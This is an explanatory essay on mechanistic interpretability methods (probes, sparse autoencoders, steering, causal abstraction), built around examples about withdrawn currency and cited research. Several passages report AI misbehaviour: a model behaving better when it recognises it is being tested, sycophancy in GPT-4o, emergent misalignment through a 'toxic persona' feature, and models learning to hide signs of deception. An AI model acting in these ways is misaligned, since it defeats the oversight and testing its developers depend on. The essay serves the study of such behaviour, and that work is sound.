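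The argument about length is convincing against attempts to summarise a whole model in a paragraph, but less so against explanations of a single answer, since the account of the Dallas question takes one sentence. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* makes the good point that to be certain of such an account, you would have to understand the rest of the network well enough to show that nothing in it undermines the account. But biologists explain a good deal even though they rarely have that kind of certainty.

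Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, in which researchers find a pattern of activity across many units that corresponds to something like honesty, then strengthen or suppress it. This method measures and changes activations, so in the terms used for brains it is still neural-level, though closer to scanning a region than to recording single cells. Someone who rejected all neural-level explanations would explain the rupee answer by the texts the developers trained the network on and the kinds of answer they rewarded.

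### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed studying any system that processes information at three levels: what it does and why (computational), what representations and steps it uses (algorithmic), and what physical parts carry out those steps (implementation). *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these levels with a cash register and recommends them to people who study artificial networks. The last column below applies them to the old rupee notes.

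| Level | Cash register | Language model asked about the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | It adds up prices | It produces an answer about which notes are legal tender |
| Algorithmic | It adds decimal digits from the right and carries | It might identify the note, retrieve its status and then answer |
| Implementation | Gears or silicon chips | Particular units, layers and connections |

He and his colleagues think that interpretability researchers have concentrated on the implementation level and neglected the computational one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the implementation level differently, as the multiplication of large tables of numbers and the chips that perform it. They say that people already know essentially everything about this level. In their view, researchers lack an account of the algorithm.

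So even researchers who work from the bottom up want more than a list of a model's connection strengths. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the charge that the field is reductionist. Like Craver, they think mechanisms exist at many levels, so a researcher can look for one without regarding the smaller parts as more real or more important.

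Williams and colleagues also deny that a network has one true set of parts. Depending on the settings they choose, researchers may find a single feature for money or separate ones for coins, banknotes and debts. Researchers often take this variation as a sign that they haven't yet found the real features. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which is the correct division of nature. They would judge a division by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) similarly compares six approaches to interpretability by their goals, assumptions and trade-offs.

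This freedom has limits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two teams whose explanations of how the same model did the same task both seemed valid but contradicted each other. A pluralist can accept both a general money feature and several narrower ones, just as a map can show a city as one dot or as a hundred streets. But if one team claims that the model calculated an answer by multiplying and the other claims that it recalled the answer, at least one team is wrong. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that judging explanations by their usefulness can also excuse vagueness, if researchers claim success on easy tasks and avoid asking whether their results hold elsewhere.

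### What changes when researchers can see everything

A brain scan can't separate individual neurons, but interpretability researchers who have a model's files can read every activation exactly, change any of them and run the same question again. Potts (2025) argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that networks should be easier to understand than living things because researchers have this access, people built the networks, and the networks are closed, deterministic systems.

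Such access makes it easier to rule out false alarms like the one that may have affected the study of franc and euro coins. If each of 30 million features had a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeming to distinguish valid notes from withdrawn ones by luck, about 3,000 would do so. Researchers could retest those 3,000 on new questions the same afternoon, and if the chances were independent, probably none would seem to distinguish the notes again.

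However, better access doesn't guarantee understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call neural networks an example of the pitfalls of reductionism, because researchers know every part and still don't understand the whole. Much the same is true of the worm *C. elegans*, which researchers have fully mapped.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, set out the steps from observing something in a network to explaining what the network does. They recommend treating the choice of what to study, whether a unit, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis that could be wrong. They also distinguish information that a network contains from information it uses. Neuroscientists can decode an object's category from activity in many visual areas of the human brain, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Similarly, a model's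 activations might differ between the old rupee notes and the new ones without the difference affecting its answer.

Changing an activation and observing the effect gives better evidence, but it can also mislead. Hu and colleagues describe a region of the zebra finch's brain that seems essential for song, because the bird's singing suffers at once when researchers suddenly silence the region. But birds recover their song after losing the region permanently. Sudden silencing apparently disturbs other parts of the brain that depend on it. Artificial networks can mislead in the opposite way, because later components may partly compensate when researchers disable an attention head. The head can then look unimportant even though the network normally relies on it. Such compensation complicates an argument by Hendrycks and Hiscott, which is based on models that behave much the same after researchers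 remove entire layers.

The argument from irrelevant detail still applies when researchers can inspect every component of a network. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which circuits kept roughly the same algorithm across training and across models of different sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. This is multiple realization in artificial networks, and it is better documented than most of the examples Fodor could offer for brains in 1974. If models of several sizes all make the same mistake about the old notes, the algorithm they share explains this better than a list of each model's components.

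Externalism also applies to artificial networks, which make it easier to illustrate. Suppose a language model's training ended the day before India withdrew the notes, and someone asks it whether they are legal tender five minutes before the midnight deadline and again five minutes after. If the wording and settings are the same, every activation can be the same too, whereas no two states of the sleeping farmer's brain would match so exactly. The model answers yes both times, but only the first answer is true. The activations may explain why the model answered yes, but not why that answer became false at midnight.

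It is also unclear what makes an internal pattern represent money. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation (the pattern itself) from its content (what the pattern represents). Researchers can find a vehicle by examining activations, but they need a theory of what gives a representation its content to decide whether the pattern represents money, the word "money", or anything people can pay with. Burge would expect that theory to involve a community of speakers. Language models often accept corrections about words, as the patient in his thought experiment did. But a sycophantic model might accept a false correction just as readily, so a model's acceptance is weaker evidence than the patient's of deference to people who know what the word means.

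Even an explanation of one answer may have to include things outside the network. Many AI products combine a model with other software, such as web search. If the search returned an out-of-date page about Indian currency, that page would be a large part of the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a group of AI systems, which they compare to a marketplace, could behave in ways that studying each system separately would not explain. If a thousand trading programs came to use some token as money, studying the inside of any one program would explain the token's value no better than studying Jack's brain explains the use of salt.

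Hu and colleagues stress that a mechanism inside a model is at most a source of hypotheses about the world, which researchers must test with other evidence. For example, if a model represented money mainly as a kind of debt, this wouldn't support the theory that money began as credit, because the model might have learned from many economists who believe that theory.

### What the explanation is for

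The most useful level depends on what people want to do. A bank that wants to know how often a model makes mistakes about withdrawn currency can ask it about a few hundred notes and count the errors. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on a massive amount of adversarial testing. He would still invest in interpretability, because he expects such tests to fail eventually as situations become more adversarial.

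Developers can often repair a model without knowing its circuits. Potts's example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from its behaviour. OpenAI traced the causes by informal analysis and fixed them by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a responsible circuit. The rupee answer might be just as easy to diagnose. If the model answers correctly when the man doesn't mention that he owns a bundle of the notes, sycophancy is a likely cause.

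Behaviour is a poorer guide when a model can detect that it is being tested. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes Anthropic's tests of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which its rate of misbehaviour fell to zero, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts, used the difference as a measure of test recognition, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers understood very little of the model's internal workings, but a purely behavioural test would have missed the problem.

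Google DeepMind's interpretability team concludes that partial understanding is often enough. The team has largely given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now judges methods by how well they perform on specific tasks. It admits that in work like Anthropic's, it is hard to show that the intervention removed the model's recognition of the test rather than disturbing its behaviour in some other way. A more detailed account of the mechanism could help settle this. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also objects that research aimed at practical uses may miss the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how theirs would be used.

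Detecting deception probably requires work at all three of Marr's levels. He et al. begin by asking what would count as lying for an AI system and what purpose a lie would serve, which nobody can learn from activations alone. Researchers would then have to find out how the model represents the truth, how it comes to say something else, and which parts of the network are involved. The model's false answer about the rupee notes could be a lie only if the model had represented the notes as withdrawn. The answer alone can't show that, and neither can a feature that is active for withdrawn notes, unless researchers also know what the feature does.

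Developers who find a sign of deception may be tempted to train the model until the sign disappears. Another commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points out that this rewards the model for hiding the sign as well as for being honest. The commenter thinks a deeper understanding of the network might be harder for the model to evade, which is a reason to keep studying mechanisms even while cruder methods work.

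## Testing whether a network uses a social concept

Suppose the baker lets a language model run his till. For each sale, it reads a description of what the customer has offered and answers "accept" or "refuse". It might get nearly every case right because it represents whether a payment is valid and large enough, or because it relies on a shortcut, such as accepting any note described as crisp. To tell which, researchers would have to find something inside the model that stands for "valid payment" and then show that the model's answers depend on it.

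### Why one unit rarely stands for one concept

Most units respond to a mix of concepts. The usual explanation is that a model learns far more concepts than it has units. It can represent them all by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations across many units, and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

Two units can represent three concepts in this way. Suppose that text about money sets the units to 1 and 0, text about contracts sets them to −0.5 and 0.87, and text about the weather sets them to −0.5 and −0.87. The first unit responds to all three topics, so it doesn't represent any one of them. To measure how much a text is about money, researchers multiply each activation by the matching number in the money direction, (1, 0), and add the results. Text about money scores 1, while text about contracts or the weather scores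 −0.5.

If a text is about both money and contracts, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87. The text scores 0.5 for money, 0.5 for contracts and −1 for the weather. Both topics can still be read from the activations, but each lowers the other's score. A large model has thousands of units, so its directions can be almost at right angles to each other and interfere much less.

### Probes, autoencoders and steering

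A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations without changing the model. To look for the concept "valid payment", they could label several hundred descriptions of payments as valid or invalid, record the model's activations for each, and find the weighted sum of the activations that best separates the two groups. They would then test the probe on new descriptions.

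Unlike a probe, which can find only what researchers have thought to label, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. One such autoencoder has 65,536 directions and uses 100 of them for each word or piece of a word. Researchers then label a direction by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

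A feature's label is a hypothesis that can be wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" that also responds to the first part of "coffin" and to nonsense strings containing "coffee". Another feature in the study, labelled "monetary values and financial information", apparently also responds strongly to the start of a text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested such features on easily recognised patterns in text. A feature that responds only to dollar signs would therefore pass many tests for "money".

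Hu and colleagues also cite evidence that separately trained autoencoders can learn different individual features, even though their full sets of features cover much the same space.

Steering, which means strengthening or suppressing a direction while the model runs, tests whether the direction affects the model's answers. But it doesn't show what role the direction plays in producing them. If steering made the baker's model accept more payments, the direction might stand for validity, for a large amount of money or for a general tendency to say yes. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role.

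### Legal concepts that a probe can read

Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for legal concepts in three small open models. They used a list of 26 factors that help decide trade secret disputes, such as whether a company took security measures or whether a rival bribed its employee. Another language model wrote thousands of passages of two to four sentences to illustrate the factors. People checked a sample of 220 passages and agreed with the labels on 217.

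The researchers scored each probe by how well it ranked passages with a factor above passages without it. A score of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. The probes scored at least 0.998 at the best layer for each factor. Even a single autoencoder feature scored between 0.86 and 1.00, while five features picked at random averaged less than 0.6.

However, a program that only counted words and word pairs in the passages also scored almost perfectly. The models' activations contain information about the factors, but so does the wording of the passages. The study doesn't test whether a model would use that information to decide a case.

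Some of the features seem less specific than their labels. Zhang and Ashley stress the legal difference between information that a rival could have obtained by taking a product apart and information that the rival did obtain this way. In the smallest model, the same feature, number 20148, is the best single feature for both factors, so it seems to respond to reverse engineering in general. In the other two models, one feature likewise seems to serve for both information available from public sources and information that the company itself disclosed in public.

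The analysis here depends mostly on the higher-level labels. Legal experts supplied the definitions, and the researchers needed passages sorted by those definitions before they could choose any features. The activations show where in the model the information is available, but they can't explain a legal judgement because the researchers didn't ask the models to make one.

### Matching a network to a simple model

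Causal abstraction is a more demanding test. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step in the simple model has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

For the baker's till, the simple model could be "accept if the payment is valid and the amount covers the price". It has two intermediate steps, one for validity and one for the amount. Suppose researchers think that a certain group of activations carries "amount covers price". They could test this as follows:

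1. Run the network on a valid payment of 8 for a price of 5, which it accepts, and record the group of activations.
2. Run it on a valid payment of 3 for a price of 5, which it refuses.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the group of activations with the ones recorded in the first.
4. Make the same change in the simple model by setting "amount covers price" to yes. The payment is still valid, so the simple model predicts that the answer will flip to acceptance.

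If the network now accepts the payment of 3, its behaviour matches the prediction. But the activations might encode the number 8 or the final decision to accept, and either would produce the same change. The researchers can distinguish these possibilities by inserting the same activations into other runs.

| Run that receives the activations | If they carry "amount covers price" | If they carry "the amount is 8" | If they carry "accept" |
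|---|---|---|---|
| Valid payment of 3, price 5 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Valid payment of 3, price 10 | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| Forged payment of 3, price 5 | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) reports an experiment of this kind on the language model Alpaca. It considers four simple models of how Alpaca might solve a "price tagging" task. All four solve the task perfectly, so correct answers alone could not show which, if any, described how Alpaca solved it. The researchers therefore swapped the activations thought to represent the result of a yes-or-no step.

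If researchers carry out 100 swaps on the baker's model and the network does what the simple model predicts in 92 of them, the interchange intervention accuracy is 0.92. If the simple model predicts no change in 60 of the 100 cases, perhaps because both payments cover the price, a swap with no effect would score 0.60, so that is the first baseline to beat. Reporting the other 40 cases separately would also help. If the network was right in all 60 no-change cases, it changed its answer as predicted in 32 of the other 40, or 80%.

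The researchers should also apply the whole procedure to an untrained network, whose connections have random strengths. If the untrained network scored 0.90, a score of 0.92 for the trained network would be almost no evidence that training had taught it to use this concept.

### When any network matches any algorithm

The example so far assumes that researchers know which activations to swap. If "amount covers price" is a direction across many units, they first need to find it. They usually do this with an alignment map, which converts the activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between runs, then convert the result back into activations. They train the map on many swaps so that the network's answers match the simple model's as often as possible.

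This training creates a risk that the map will do the work that researchers attribute to the network. A linear map of the usual kind can only rotate the coordinates, so it can pick out directions but not do much else. A more powerful map can perform calculations of its own. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task, under these assumptions:

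- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible answer.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to line up with the steps of the algorithm.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Intuitively, each input produces its own pattern of activations. An unlimited map can use these patterns to identify the two inputs in a swap, compute what the algorithm would answer, and produce activations that make the network give that answer. The match would then be perfect even if the algorithm were absurd. For example, the algorithm might check whether the amount offered is odd, then use one list of acceptable payments for odd amounts and another for even ones. An unlimited map could find "the amount is odd" in the baker's model whether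 or not the model used it.

Sutter and colleagues show that this problem arises in practice as well as in theory. They first used small networks whose task is to tell whether two pairs of items are both matched or both mismatched, as opposed to one of each. With a powerful map, they reached over 80% accuracy even on an untrained network.

They then tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". Of the model sizes they tried, only those with 160 million and 410 million connection strengths learned to do this. But they could also match the algorithm to models with 31 million and 70 million, which never learned the task, and the match was perfect on untrained models of every size.

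Restricting the map makes the claim that a network carries out an algorithm somewhat more informative. If researchers allow only linear maps, the accuracy follows the network's actual ability much more closely during training. But this relies on assuming that networks represent concepts as directions, and there is evidence that they represent some concepts in other ways. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself did on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task.

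Researchers can also report how complicated a map has to be to succeed. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps were enough once a model had learned the task. But they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much, and they recommend judging each case separately.

Testing the map on unfamiliar cases is probably the most convincing safeguard. The researchers' map worked on new sentences that used the names from its training set, but failed when the names were different. Researchers studying the baker's model could train their map on payments in euros and test it on payments in rupees. A map that fits only the euro cases should fail, while one that captures a general representation of "amount covers price" should have a good chance of working.

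### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

OpenAI's research on "emergent misalignment" shows how a search through activations can lead to a higher-level explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on thousands of examples of bad advice in a single field, such as car maintenance. The resulting models also behaved badly in unrelated conversations. When a user asked one for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

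The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test prompts before and after the extra training, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then steered the original model with each of these and selected the 10 that produced the most bad behaviour with no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

The most powerful feature responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o behave badly, like a comically evil character, and suppressing it made the badly behaved models behave better.

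Choosing features by the size of their effects tends to exaggerate those effects, as it may have done in the study of franc and euro coins. But the toxic persona feature was also among the 100 features that rose most when the researchers used only the training examples and ignored the test prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports stronger evidence because it identified a persona direction before any harmful training and compared the direction's effects with those of matched random directions.

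Both the activations and the label contribute to the explanation. The activations helped the researchers discover the persona, since car maintenance and counterfeiting have no obvious connection. They also gave an early warning, because the feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model's answers still showed no misalignment on the main test.

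The feature's label helps explain why bad advice about cars should lead to bad advice about money, which a rise in one feature out of 2.1 million doesn't explain by itself. A character who would give one kind of advice would plausibly give the other, so training that makes such a character more likely in one setting could also make it more likely in others.

The label also leads to predictions, and not all of them hold. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it state more falsehoods, though steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could. One toxic character therefore can't be the whole explanation. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a later study of several models, found that most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection with bad behaviour. However, features for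 sarcasm, manipulation, roleplay and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions became more active in every model.

### The price of a watch

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) come closer to studying money in *Value Entanglement*, which tests whether language models confuse what something costs with whether it is morally good. They wrote 17 sentences about good and bad actions, then made four versions of each by adding objects at different prices. In one set, someone donates a kidney while noticing a nurse's watch, which is a $25 Casio in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another. The watch's price doesn't affect how good the donation is.

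Many models nevertheless gave higher economic ratings to sentences about good actions. For Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, economic ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with moral ratings but only 0.24 with the objects' actual prices. For GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.60.

The ratings may exaggerate the confusion, though. The researchers asked for the economic value of a sentence on a scale from near $0 to over $1,000,000, and a donated kidney might reasonably have some value on that scale. They compared the models' economic ratings with shop prices, not with people's ratings, which the kidney might also have influenced.

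Cho and colleagues took the models' average activations for expensive objects, such as a Fabergé egg, and subtracted the average for cheap ones, such as a plastic Easter egg. The difference gave them a direction for economic value. When they used it to score other objects, the scores correlated with real prices at 0.77 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.78 in another model and 0.49 in a third. They found a direction for morality in the same way.

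The researchers then reversed the morality direction, turning a high moral score into an equally low one, because removing the direction, a milder intervention, had given unreliable results. They report that the reversal repaired the confusion. This is evidence that the models used something related to morality when they judged economic value, which a probe alone could not have shown.

The direction's label, "economic value", needs more testing than the activations do. A Fabergé egg is also rarer, older and more beautiful than a plastic one, so the direction might represent luxury instead. The researchers checked that it did not track the size of animals, the temperature of American states or the wetness of the weather, but none of these has much to do with luxury. A better check would include expensive things that are not luxuries, such as a tonne of copper wire.

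Even if the label is right, it refers to price, not money as an institution. A model could rank every watch correctly by price and still generate the false claim that a shop has to accept an old 500 rupee note.

### From pesetas to francs

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) ran an experiment that happens to involve currencies. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studies the representations that a model can put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculate which change in activations would make the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. They average the result over 1,000 texts to get a direction for the word. They can then use these directions to read which words a pattern of activations makes more likely, or exchange one word's direction for another's.

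In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that didn't name its language. They then swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read a question about the passage.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
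| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | More Spanish | More Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

The researchers repeated the experiment with eight passages. They could read the language's name from the activations about equally often whether the model was naming the language, answering a question that depended on it, continuing the passage or looking for a change of language. But swapping the names reliably changed the model's answers only in the first two tasks. A probe would therefore have found the same correlate in all four tasks, although the model used it in only some of them. The model must have relied on other information about the language when it continued the passage, since it still wrote in Spanish after the swap.

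This method is less vulnerable to the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified, because the directions are linear and the researchers didn't train them to make these particular exchanges succeed. The directions also work for many different questions. In a larger test, the researchers exchanged countries, months, animals and number words in 16 kinds of question, such as what a country's capital is. The answer changed to the predicted one in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange.

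A success rate of 40% is better than it looks beside the invented 92% for the baker's model, because the baseline is much lower. An exchange that had no effect would leave the original answer in place, and one that merely disrupted the model would rarely produce the capital of the right country by chance. Exchanges worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or the directions for number words may not capture how it represents them. Either possibility would make it harder to apply the method to a model that compares 8 with 5.

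Gurnee and colleagues also tested steps that the model never states. To say how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has, the model first has to identify a spider. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model identified the animal first, and not that the spider direction contained some of the number 8.

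In the currency example, the activations show which pattern changed the answers and when the model used it. The label "French" explains why the same swap changed one answer from García Márquez to Hugo and another from the peseta to the franc, which would not be obvious from a list of activations. The answers also help test the label. García Márquez was Colombian, so the original pattern seems to represent the Spanish language more than Spain.

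The basic method covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary contains as a single item. "Human rights" is two words, so it would need one of the extensions that Gurnee and colleagues describe. Legal tender should be easier to test. Researchers could ask a model whether a shop has to accept a banknote, whether the note can settle a debt and what colour it is. As the model read each question, they could swap its internal representation of "valid" for that of "expired". If the swap changed the first two answers but not the third, the model would seem to be using a general representation of the note's status. If only the answer about the shop changed, the representation would need a narrower label.
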